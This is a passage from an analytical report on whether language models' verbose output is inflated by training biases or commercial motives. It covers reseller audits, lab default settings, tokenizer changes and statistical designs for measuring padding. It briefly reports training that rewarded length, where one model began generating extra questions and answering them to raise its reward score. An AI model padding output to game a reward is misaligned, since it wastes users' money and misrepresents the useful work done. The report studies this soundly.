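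Chen and colleagues report an average detection rate of 85.1% on the four open-weight models. That average covers providers that lengthen anywhere from none to all of their answers, so the rate should be higher for a provider that lengthens every answer. The rate ranged from 91% for the easiest combination of model and intervention to 63% for the hardest. The average rose to 94.4% with 50 questions instead of 20.

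The audit's false alarm rate averaged below 2% across the models, whether the provider added no standing instruction, a general one about being helpful, or one about safety. The exception was Qwen3-32B, the largest model, which the audit falsely flagged 0.09% of the time with no instruction but 7.3% of the time with "You are a helpful assistant". That instruction doesn't ask for longer answers, so the audit can be sensitive to changes unrelated to inflation.

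### Seven flagged services out of fifteen

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 services that sell access to GPT models, without naming them. The audit flagged seven. Grouping the results by the model that each service advertised shows a pattern:

| Advertised model | Services | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 |
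| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The audit flagged none of the four services offering GPT-4o mini and seven of the other 11. If the advertised model made no difference, all seven flags would fall among those 11 services only about 5% of the time. So the results may depend on the model as well as on the seller.

If the laboratory error rates apply, chance can't plausibly explain seven flags among 15 services. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, and 7.3%, the worst rate in the tests, would produce about one. Either some sellers were lengthening answers, or the audit raises far more false alarms on these models than on the ones the researchers used to set it up.

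The audit's 60% threshold was chosen using small open-weight models that usually answered a multiple-choice question in a few words. A newer GPT model might explain its choice on some questions without being asked, so requesting reasoning would add few tokens. The audit also assumes that the user can see every billed token. If the token counts for the newer models included hidden reasoning, that reasoning could outweigh the change in the visible answer.

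It wouldn't take many such questions to trigger a flag. Suppose a service is honest, and each question independently has some small chance of scoring 1. The audit flags the service if three or more of the 20 questions do so:

| Chance that a question scores 1 | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 32% |

A modest change in how a model answers could therefore make a reliable audit unreliable. The scores give this explanation some support. All eight sellers of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 1, so each had at least one question on which the request for reasoning added 60% or less. With GPT-4o mini, the request added more than 60% on all 80 questions.

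Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly 3, the threshold. A total of 3 can come from two questions, one scoring 2 and the other 1, or from all 20 questions scoring 1, since the audit counts only the top three. The second case would be much stronger evidence of inflation, but the total doesn't distinguish the two. No service scored above 4. Heavy inflation of every answer could easily produce three questions on which the request added nothing, for a total of 6. The scores therefore fit occasional or mild lengthening better than heavy lengthening of every answer. They also fit honest services whose models sometimes explain themselves unprompted.

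If the services sold the models they advertised, the choice of model can't explain all the differences in their scores. One seller of GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 and the other scored 0, which means the request lengthened every answer from the second seller by more than 60%. Sellers of GPT-5.4 also fell on both sides of the threshold. If the models and settings were identical, these differences would have to come from chance or from something the sellers did.

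Longer answers need not come from a scheme to raise bills. A reseller might add its own standing instructions, choose a different reasoning setting or quietly serve another model. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases billed output as inflation, even if the provider says the change was meant to improve quality. This is reasonable from the customer's point of view, since the customer pays either way, but it means that a flag is not evidence of motive. Chen and colleagues don't claim that any of the seven services lengthened answers deliberately, and they stress that the services' true configurations are unknown.

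### What a test of the official service would add

The most useful next step would be to run the same 40 calls on OpenAI's own service, with the same models and settings. If GPT-5.4 mini also scored 3 there, the flags for its resellers would mean little. If it repeatedly scored 0, something about the resellers would have to explain their higher scores. The auditor could afford to repeat the test many times, since 40 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost only $1.60 even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens.

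An official baseline also allows a direct comparison of lengths. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared ten unnamed resellers' versions of GPT-4o with the official one, using the same kinds of prompts, in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They also checked whether each bill matched the reseller's published prices and reported token counts. Input was similar throughout, at 137,000 to 142,000 tokens.

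| Service | Output tokens | Bill compared with published prices |
|---|---|---|
| Official service | 201,060 | Matched |
| Seven resellers | 199,124 to 226,935 | Matched |
| Reseller A | 196,651 | 7.6% too high |
| Reseller B | 213,446 | 62.8% too high |
| Reseller C | 365,097 | Matched |

Reseller C's output token count was 82% higher than the official service's, while no other reseller's was more than 13% higher. Someone who checked its bill without comparing it with the official service would have found nothing wrong, because Reseller C charged the correct price for the tokens it reported.

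The cause is uncertain. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify models from their answers. It identified 98% of the official answers as GPT-4o but only 86% of reseller C's, so another model may have written some of reseller C's answers. However, the classifier uses length, so unusually long answers could have confused it. Another reseller's answers were identified as GPT-4o only 47% of the time, yet its output was just 4% above the official figure, so substituting a model evidently doesn't have to make answers much longer.

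Substitution also makes the audit by Chen and colleagues harder to interpret. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5, one reseller's answers matched the advertised model only 13% of the time. If the two sellers of GPT-5.6 Luna were serving different models, we couldn't tell from their different scores whether either was lengthening answers.

Resellers A and B are the clearest cases of overcharging here. They billed more than their published prices and reported token counts implied. The excess did not come from false counts or longer answers, and it could have been deliberate or the result of a billing software error or an outdated price list. Customers can catch this kind of overcharge by multiplying the reported tokens by the listed prices and comparing the result with the bill.

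### Resellers are not labs

None of these field results implicates OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Resellers don't train the models they sell, so lengthening by resellers can't explain why a model is wordy when bought directly from the lab. Resellers may also be more tempted to cheat than the labs, since many are little known and customers can easily switch to another service offering the same model.

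Public complaints about the labs' own charges have been about billing errors and advertised usage, not inflated token counts. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reports an estimate of overcharges and attributes them to errors. Claude subscribers have sued Anthropic over how it advertised the usage included in its most expensive plans, and Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

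Auditing a lab for deliberate lengthening would be harder than auditing a reseller. An auditor can compare the length of a reseller's answers with those from the lab's own service, but can't use that service as a baseline when the lab itself is under suspicion.

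## Do the labs' own choices favour longer or shorter output?

After training, a lab can still change how much a model writes and what that output costs through default settings, standing instructions and the choice of tokenizer. Many of these decisions are public. Some have shortened output and some have raised bills, and labs mostly cite quality and speed as their reasons.

### Fewer tokens as a selling point

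Labs now advertise models that use fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* compares that model with the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher with 48% fewer.

For every 100,000 output tokens Sonnet needed, Opus at medium effort needed 24,000. An Opus token cost far less than four times as much as a Sonnet token, so Anthropic would earn less from the Opus output.

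Anthropic credits the savings to less backtracking, less redundant exploration and less verbose reasoning. The savings are on long tasks, where a model could fix a bug with half the tokens and still end with a padded summary, so the figures don't show that its prose became more concise. The announcement also quotes early customers, one of whom reports using up to 65% fewer tokens. Anthropic picked the quotations, but its choice suggests that it expects buyers to care about token use.

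OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) says the model has "been trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries". If that is accurate, at least one lab that sells tokens trains its best model to use fewer of them.

The customer doesn't necessarily get the savings, though, because the lab can raise the price per token. APIYI, a reseller, reports OpenAI's claim as roughly 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. The same task would then cost

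0.30 × 2.5 = 0.75

of what it cost before, a saving of 25%. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis found less of a saving on coding tasks. At maximum effort, Astra cost about the same as Sol and scored two points higher, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*. With prices 2.5 times as high, an equal bill implies about 60% fewer tokens.

In that case OpenAI earns the same revenue from 40% as many tokens. Its profit may not have risen, because each Astra token could cost more to generate than a Sol token. But the example shows that a lab can protect its revenue without making the model wordy, by selling fewer tokens at a higher price.

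OpenAI had raised its price per token before. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reports that GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens, up from $10 for GPT-5, and that the input price rose by the same 40%. To keep the bill unchanged, a customer would have had to use 29% fewer tokens. More recently, prices for the top models have fallen. Anthropic cut the output price of its Fable models from $50 to $40 with version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $40, down from $50 for the first Astra.

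### Written guidance on length

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". GPT-5, released the following year, still wrote far more than necessary in reply to YapBench's vague prompts, so an instruction like this doesn't guarantee short answers.

Some of the labs' guidance has favoured longer output. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard questions that needed calculation, in order to make the answers more accurate. Models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

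In the same article, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Deliberately training a model to pad its answers would break that commitment. Knowingly leaving padding in place would also be hard to reconcile with it, since OpenAI says it treats conflicts between a model's behaviour and the Spec as serious bugs.

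However, OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Length bias from preference data could be one example. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so it may not constrain prices or default settings. A company's public promise is only modest evidence of what it does, although OpenAI would be embarrassed if an employee revealed that it had broken this one.

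Anthropic uses its equivalent document in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets no rule on answer length in its discussion of helpfulness, but it discourages some common kinds of padding, such as unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats, and more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

The guidance also gives Claude reasons to write more than the minimum. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants to hear about others. YapBench would count much of this as surplus. If Claude follows the guidance, some of its extra text will come from guessing what the user needs, and it will sometimes guess wrong.

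Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but that it should not give the company's interests special weight when deciding how to help people. A model that followed this instruction wouldn't pad its answers to raise a customer's bill, but it could still pad them because raters had rewarded length.

### How much reasoning customers get by default

Customers can usually reduce how much a model writes. OpenAI explains on a help page how to shorten responses with length caps, reasoning and verbosity settings, and clearer instructions, and gives cost as one reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a test feature that lets developers set the reasoning effort separately for each message. A lab that only wanted to sell more tokens would have little reason to offer these controls.

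But controls only help people who use them. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, it added startup notices and a visible selector so that users could raise it again. Most kept the lower default, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. So the default probably affects the average bill more than the range of options does.

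The labs have chosen different defaults for developers who pay by the token. In July 2026, Moon checked what happens when a developer doesn't choose an effort level. The three GPT-5.6 models use medium effort. Anthropic's documentation gives high effort for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Fable 5 also rejects any request to switch reasoning off. With no effort level set, three of these models did as follows on 30 competition mathematics problems:

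| Model | Default effort | Correct | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Medium | 93% | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | 91% | 7.0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | High | 100% | 21.6 cents |

A developer who left the setting at its default paid three times as much for Sonnet as for Terra and got about the same accuracy. But the models differ in price and ability, and "high" at one lab needn't mean more reasoning than "medium" at another. Anthropic probably gets more of its revenue from metered sales than OpenAI does, so its higher default fits the commercial hypothesis. With only two companies to compare, that could easily be a coincidence.

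A better comparison is between products from the same lab. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide to Claude, Fable 5.1 defaults to high effort for developers and in Claude Code, and to medium effort in the Claude chat app and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Developers pay by the token and most chat app users don't, so this also looks like Anthropic giving more reasoning to the people who pay for it.

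Claude Code does not fit the pattern. Many of its users have subscriptions, so Anthropic bears the cost of their extra reasoning, at least until they reach their usage limits. They still get high effort by default. Programming benefits more from long reasoning than casual chat does, so the type of task explains these defaults at least as well as the method of payment does.

### Three changes to one default

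The default in Claude Code changed three times in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has explained why:

| Date | Default effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | High, for Opus 4.6 | None given |
| 4 March | Medium | Long delays that made the program seem frozen |
| 7 April | High | Users said they preferred more capable answers |
| 16 April | Extra high, for Opus 4.7 | Suited to coding and other long tasks |

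The March change is hard to explain as an attempt to sell more tokens, because it reduced token use. It would have saved Anthropic money on subscribers, whose computing the company pays for itself, so cutting costs is a possible motive. Anthropic says that medium effort was only slightly less capable in its tests, and that it reduced delays and helped users get more out of their usage limits.

Users then complained that Claude had become worse. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, even though it would use more tokens (Fortune, 2026). Self-service Enterprise customers pay for their usage, so the plan would have brought in more revenue from them. But when Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it raised the default to extra-high on all plans, including the flat-rate ones.

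Complaints about quality therefore seem to have mattered more than saving compute or selling tokens. They also give a lab a reason to prefer too much reasoning to too little, because users notice a worse answer more readily than unhelpful reasoning, especially if they can't read the reasoning.

Another change from the same weeks shows how usage can rise by accident. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug made the program delete reasoning on every later turn as well. The service then had to reprocess material it would otherwise have reused at a discount, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. An outsider who saw only the usage figures might have suspected the company of increasing usage on purpose.

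### Paying for text that customers can't read

Labs bill hidden reasoning at the output price. In 2025, Nous Research measured how many characters models returned per billed token, including any reasoning or summary. Open-weight models returned about 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for ordinary text. Gemini models returned about 1. OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3, so their customers received roughly a tenth of the text they paid for.

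The bill also didn't reliably show how much of the output was reasoning, though the total was still usable. Nous Research found that Anthropic's service reported the length of the reasoning summary instead of the reasoning itself, while some other models had reported reasoning counts larger than their total output.

Labs have a reason unrelated to billing for hiding a model's reasoning, but hiding it also makes excess length easier to tolerate, because users won't complain about repeated checks they can't see.

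### Claude Opus 4.7 and its new tokenizer

Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had the same listed price as Opus 4.6 but a new tokenizer. Anthropic said the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text and would turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. It also said that the model thinks more at higher effort levels.

The token count rose by more than 35% for some text. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Simon Willison (2026) found that Opus 4.7's system prompt took 7,335 tokens with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the old one, a 46% increase. The count for a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. Based on the system prompt result, Willison predicted that Opus 4.7 would be about 40% more expensive to use.

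That prediction assumes that answers stay the same length, and they didn't. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many labs' models, studied over a million requests from customers who had mostly used Opus 4.6 and then moved to 4.7. It keeps its own token count, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token whatever the model. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, could therefore separate the change in how Anthropic counts text from the change in how much text the model writes:

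| Length of prompt (OpenRouter's tokens) | Anthropic's tokens for the same amount of text | Median answer length | Cost per million OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | +34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | +32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | +32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | +33% | +26% | +15.3% |

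The change in output tokens is the change in the amount of text multiplied by the change in tokens per piece of text. On short prompts, the answer has 0.38 times as much text and 1.45 times as many tokens per piece, so the customer pays for 0.55 times as many output tokens. On prompts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the answer has 1.30 times as much text and 1.34 times as many tokens per piece, so the customer pays for 1.74 times as many.

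What this does to the bill depends on how much of it is output. Take a prompt of 600 tokens and another of 15,000, both by OpenRouter's count, with the median answers that Summerville reports and no discount for reused input. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the costs are:

| | Opus 4.6 | New tokenizer, old answer length | New tokenizer, new answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
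| Short prompt | 1.17 cents | 1.71 cents | 0.95 cents |
| Long prompt | 9.09 cents | 12.13 cents | 12.34 cents |

With the short prompt, the tokenizer adds 0.54 cents to the bill, but the shorter answer saves 0.76 cents. With the long prompt, the tokenizer adds about 3 cents and the longer answer adds only 0.2 cents. Answers to long prompts grew by 30%, but nearly all of the increase in the bill in this example comes from counting the prompt differently.

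The short request in this example gets 19% cheaper, while Summerville found a fall of 1.6%. The unit may explain much of the difference, because Summerville measured cost per million tokens and doesn't specify whether those include the answer. If they do, a shorter answer lowers both the cost and the number of tokens it is divided by. In the example, the cost per million tokens would rise by about 2% even though the customer pays 19% less. The 1.6% figure could therefore understate what customers saved on short prompts.

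The real increase for long prompts was also smaller than in the example, and Summerville credits caching, which lets customers reuse earlier input at a 90% discount. But the discount lowers the percentage increase only if it applies to a larger share of the input than before, so customers must have drawn more of their input from the cache after switching, perhaps because their sessions ran longer or their software had improved. So the net costs in the first table partly reflect changes in how people worked.

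The comparison has other limits. The same customers may have asked different questions, since people often try harder tasks on a new model. OpenRouter bases its count on characters, so it presumably misses reasoning that Anthropic doesn't return, and a 62% shorter answer could follow longer hidden reasoning. OpenRouter also makes money by selling model access, although it isn't obvious which result would have benefited it.

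Most Opus use on OpenRouter is programming by agents, which tends to involve long prompts, so the typical heavy user probably paid more. This is mixed evidence for the commercial hypothesis. A tokenizer that produces a third more tokens at an unchanged price works much like a price rise, and customers who compare only listed prices won't notice. But Anthropic announced the change, and it now has to process the extra tokens, which it could have avoided by raising the listed price. Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves the model, but outsiders can't easily check this because they can't run Opus 4.7 with the old one.

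Either way, it isn't evidence of padding. On short prompts, where padding is easiest to recognise, the model wrote far less than its predecessor.

### A length limit that lasted four days

Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 "quite verbose" compared with Opus 4.6, and says this makes it smarter on hard problems but also increases its output tokens. This description seems to conflict with OpenRouter's short-prompt results and with the benchmark of Du and colleagues, where Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as 4.6. It may apply mainly to long programming sessions, where OpenRouter's customers also got longer answers.

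Before the release, Anthropic tried to reduce the model's wordiness through training, instructions and changes to how Claude Code displays reasoning. One instruction set a limit of 25 words for text between actions and 100 words for final answers, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and shipped the instruction with the model on 16 April.

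Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. On one test, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

This is a rare public example of a lab weighing length against quality. The company noticed that its model was wordy and tried to make it write less, but dropped one correction after finding that it reduced quality. That is evidence against deliberate lengthening. The case also fits Lamparth and colleagues' results with length penalties, where a loss of accuracy appeared on one test but not on a standard one.

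The tolerance hypothesis is still possible, because it concerns what a lab does when a correction is easy and safe. Anthropic added the limit to Claude Code, where many users pay a flat fee, but never gave it to its other customers. A lab that corrected length only where length cost it money would do the same. An innocent explanation is that developers who buy access directly write their own standing instructions, so Anthropic had no comparable place to put the limit. Changes made in training would reach both groups, and Anthropic says it used training too, but doesn't say how much difference that made.

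### Why did open-weight models use more tokens?

Nous Research found in 2025 that open-weight models used more tokens than closed ones, and suggested that closed labs had cut their models' token use to reduce running costs. Successive closed models used fewer tokens, while newer versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen used more.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was widest on questions where reasoning was least useful. Open-weight models used about three times as many tokens on average for questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia, but less than twice as many for mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Every model got the one-word questions right, so the gap there can't be due to weaker models needing more work to find the answer.

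The reasoning shows what the models used their tokens for. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1 generated the answer, a second check, speculation about whether the question was for a school assignment, and a possible mention of the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. Both models correctly solved a problem about apple trees, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b used 268.

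But the explanation based on running costs doesn't easily account for gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model. Other companies can run it at no cost to OpenAI, yet it used the fewest tokens of any model in the study on the one-word questions. Nous Research suggests that it inherited its terse style from OpenAI's closed models. Running costs may have led OpenAI to develop that style, but the example shows that the lab's methods matter more than whether a particular model is open.

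Other models also fit the explanation poorly. Before gpt-oss, the most token-efficient open-weight model was one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, yet Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when models generate more tokens. Mistral's Magistral models used the most tokens, up to ten times as many as the most token-efficient closed models on the one-word questions. Yet Mistral kept the larger Magistral model closed and sold access to it. DeepSeek also pays to run its own models for customers, including Nous Research, which bought access to DeepSeek-R1 from it.

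Priorities may explain more. Nous Research suggests that open-weight developers were aiming for high benchmark scores, which don't penalise long reasoning, while closed labs were also thinking about everyday use. The leading closed labs may also have learned sooner how to train a model to reason briefly without losing accuracy, which is difficult. Competition could also matter, because a closed lab that charges more per token has to use fewer tokens to keep its cost per task reasonable next to that of a cheap open-weight model.

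The study is too small to show which of these explanations is right. It used five one-word questions, six mathematics problems and a few puzzles, with five attempts at each. More recent results are mixed. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used far more tokens than GPT-5.4 for similar accuracy, though DeepSeek ran at a much higher effort setting. In YapBench, which measures only the visible answer, the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro was wordier than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2.

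The comparison still counts against a strong version of the commercial hypothesis, because models can become very wordy even when their developers gain little from selling tokens. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect at labs that do sell tokens.

### Has anyone at a lab linked length to revenue?

In these announcements, guidelines and incident reports, nobody at a lab gives token revenue as a reason for making output longer. Anthropic's staff explain their defaults in terms of delays, quality and usage limits. OpenAI addresses the question most directly, saying that it doesn't intend to optimise responses for revenue.

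The absence of an admission is weak evidence that revenue plays no part, because a company would be unlikely to publish such a reason and usually keeps its discussions about model releases and default settings private. Revenue could also have an effect without anyone mentioning it, if teams looked harder for savings on subscription products than on metered ones. Evidence of that would have to come from internal records or from former employees willing to describe how the decisions were made.

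## What measurement would separate the training cause from the commercial one?

A commercial motive can affect a model through its training, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Suppose a lab wants to sell more tokens and tells its raters to prefer thorough answers. Anyone who examined the training run would find an ordinary length bias. The same is true if a lab trains toward a leaderboard because a high rank attracts customers, or if it knows about the bias and keeps delaying a fix.

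Measuring the model can therefore show where padding enters, but not why the company allowed it. To learn whether the model would write less if nobody earned anything from the extra text, researchers need a case where the same model is billed in different ways, or records of how people at the company made their decisions.

Four kinds of test could help, and the three hypotheses make these predictions about them:

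| Test | Training alone | Deliberate lengthening | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure padding after each training stage | Grows when training starts to reward preferences, roughly as the length coefficient predicts | May grow more than predicted, or appear only with settings added after training | Same as training alone |
| Compare the same weights across sellers and plans | Same padding everywhere | More padding where the seller profits from it | Same padding, except where a lab has fixed it on flat plans only |
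| Follow a product that changes its billing | No change compared with similar products | Padding rises after a move to metered billing | No sudden change, but later fixes come more slowly |
| Read internal records | Nobody noticed the bias, or fixes lowered quality | Someone chose longer output to raise revenue | People knew of a safe fix and didn't use it, especially on metered plans |

Some of these predictions overlap. If a lab deliberately trained one wordy model and sold it on every plan, the padding would be the same across plans, as it would if training alone were responsible. Finding no difference between plans would count against plan-specific lengthening, but it wouldn't rule out that the lab made the model wordy on purpose.

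### What to count

The study should measure padding rather than total length. The best available measure is the one Borisov and colleagues used, the number of characters beyond a sufficient answer. Their prompts can be answered in a few words, so a fuller test would add tasks that need longer answers, such as explaining a contract clause to a tenant. Several people would have to agree on what that tenant needs to know. Judges who don't know where a reply came from should then check that it is correct and mark any extra material a reader could reasonably want.

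Both services must receive the same prompt, reasoning effort, standing instructions and length cap. The prompt must match word for word because even tone can affect output length. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite versions of a prompt produced more output tokens than polite versions of the same prompt.

When two services answer the same prompt, the same length is sufficient for both, so any difference in length is a difference in surplus text. A small percentage difference in length can mean a much larger percentage difference in surplus. If 700 characters are sufficient and one service writes 1,000 while the other writes 1,050, the second answer is 5% longer but has 17% more surplus text.

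For hidden reasoning, testers can compare billed tokens at the same accuracy, provided that both services use the same tokenizer.

### How many prompts are enough?

Answer lengths vary in proportion, so it is best to compare their logarithms. For each prompt, take

d = ln(length from service A) − ln(length from service B)

If A's answers are typically 5% longer, d averages ln 1.05, or about 0.0488. Suppose d has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

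n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.0488² ≈ 820 prompts

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Other differences would need:

| Difference in length | Paired prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 820 |
| 10% | 220 |
| 20% | 60 |

A set of 304 prompts, the size of YapBench, could reliably detect a difference of about 8%. The standard deviation is an assumption, so testers should first estimate it with a small pilot. If it were 0.7, they would need about 1,600 prompts to detect a 5% difference.

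At 400 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, 820 answers from each of two services would cost about $16, far less than writing 820 sufficient answers.

### Padding at each stage of training

A lab can find out where padding enters by saving a copy of the model after each training stage and giving every copy the same prompts. It can then compare how much the answers lengthen with the earlier prediction, g·s²/β. The lab can estimate the length coefficient g by having raters compare answers that differ only in padding, and the spread of lengths s by having the starting model answer the same prompt many times. The drift penalty β is in the training settings.

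If the formula predicts 200 extra tokens and the answers grow by 320, the other 120 show that the prediction is incomplete, but they are not evidence of a commercial motive. If each token adds 0.001 in real quality, as in the earlier example, that accounts for 100 of them. A small error in the inputs could also explain the gap. The formula gives 200 if raters pick an answer with 100 needless tokens 55% of the time, and about 320 if they pick it 58% of the time. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes over 1,000 comparisons. The formula also depends on the square of s, so answers that vary by 126 tokens instead of 100 would have the same effect.

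If better estimates still left 120 tokens unexplained, and judges agreed that those tokens were padding, the lab should check what else changed at that stage. It might find harder training questions, an averaging rule that favours long answers, or a term that somebody added to the reward. Only the added reward term would suggest intent. Even if the growth had matched the prediction exactly, somebody could still have chosen the rater instructions or a weak drift penalty to increase revenue.

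A lab could train two policies that differ only in what it told the raters. One group of raters would follow the usual instructions, and the other would also mark down needless text. The difference in padding between the two policies would show how much the instructions matter, but not why the lab chose them.

The closest published example comes from Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. They work at T-Tech, which runs its own model for more than 200 internal applications. T-Tech pays for the computing and sells none of these tokens, so longer answers only cost it money. While developing the training method on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, they recorded average length and a quality score on two sets of prompts:

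| Version | Public test: tokens | Public test: score | Company prompts: tokens | Company prompts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,116 | 54.4 | 221 | 52.2 |
| After imitating a larger model's answers | 1,388 | 74.9 | 308 | 54.8 |
| Then preference training (DPO) | 2,064 | 85.1 | 384 | 57.4 |
| Or DPO with data favouring shorter answers | 2,010 | 85.6 | 375 | 57.1 |
| Or GRPO with a length penalty | 1,274 | 82.7 | 362 | 59.1 |
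| Or GRPO with a length penalty and stronger drift penalty | 1,220 | 86.0 | 320 | 58.3 |

Preference training added 676 tokens on the public test, a 49% increase, even though the company had good reason to want short answers. Most of that growth was unnecessary for the test score, because the last version scored slightly higher with 41% fewer tokens. When Tsymboi and colleagues tried GRPO with only the reward model's score, the model began generating extra questions and answering them.

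Tsymboi and colleagues also trained a larger model with a reward model adapted to the company's own preference data. On company prompts, its answers were longer than under the general reward model (362 tokens on average, compared with 286) and scored slightly lower. They suspect that the adapted reward model had learned superficial style preferences from the data.

This is good evidence that training can lengthen answers even when the trainer earns nothing from tokens. It is weaker evidence of how much padding the training produces, because a judge model scored the answers and nobody compared them with sufficient ones. T-Tech also started with a model from Alibaba, which does sell tokens, and trained it to imitate another model from the same family. Alibaba's choices could therefore have influenced the first two rows of the table, but they can't easily explain the jump when T-Tech added preference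 training.

Not every kind of training makes answers longer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared each of two small Qwen models before and after training on problems with checkable answers, using 256 answers per question from each version. The average answer length hardly changed. A fair test of the training explanation should therefore examine preference training and training on checkable problems separately.

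Outsiders can measure padding this way for open models whose developers release a copy from each training stage, as Hu and colleagues did for length with Tülu 2. For Claude, GPT or Gemini, only the company that built the model has the intermediate copies.

### The same weights from different sellers

If two companies run identical weights, training can't explain why one company's answers are longer. Open-weight models are especially useful here because many hosts sell access to the same model and a tester can also run it privately.

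The private copy matters because most hosts charge by the token. If fifteen such hosts all padded their answers, comparing them with one another would not reveal the padding. A tester who runs the published weights with the same settings has a baseline from a copy that earns no revenue. Including hosts that sell the model for a flat fee would be even better.

Researchers should first work out which seller would gain from longer output. For example, Feng and Stiller's model implies that when a lab pays a cloud company a fixed fee and charges users by the token, the lab wants long output and the cloud company wants short output. Pooling services controlled by labs with those controlled by cloud companies could therefore hide a real effect in both. Researchers would need to know something about the contracts, which are usually private, or focus on hosts that run the model on their own machines.

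Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to padding. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues studied requests to hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found differences in speed, context limits, error handling and supported features. Answer lengths also varied widely between applications. Customers choose hosts to suit their work, so Li and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from their traffic data. Sending every host the same prompts removes the differences between customers but leaves the technical differences between hosts.

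Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows large differences among 15 hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model. The average cost per task ranges from about 7 cents at CoreWeave to 76 cents at Cerebras. Cost also depends on the price per token and on discounts for reused input, so that gap isn't evidence of padding. Accuracy, measured as a percentage of a reference service's score, ranges from 78% at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock, so some hosts probably run the model differently.

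Failed requests could also bias a comparison of lengths. DeepInfra failed on 31.6% of requests in these tests, while four hosts failed on almost none. If long answers are more likely to time out, the average length of the answers that arrive will be misleadingly low. Testers should retry every failure and report how many prompts never got an answer.

A host might also lengthen answers by accident while trying to cut costs. Many hosts quantize models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models often wrote more after quantization, usually a little more at four bits and much more at three. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that output stayed close to its original length at moderate settings but grew longer at aggressive ones, especially for small models. The customer would pay for the extra tokens, but the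 host might not know about them.

#### Checking that the weights match

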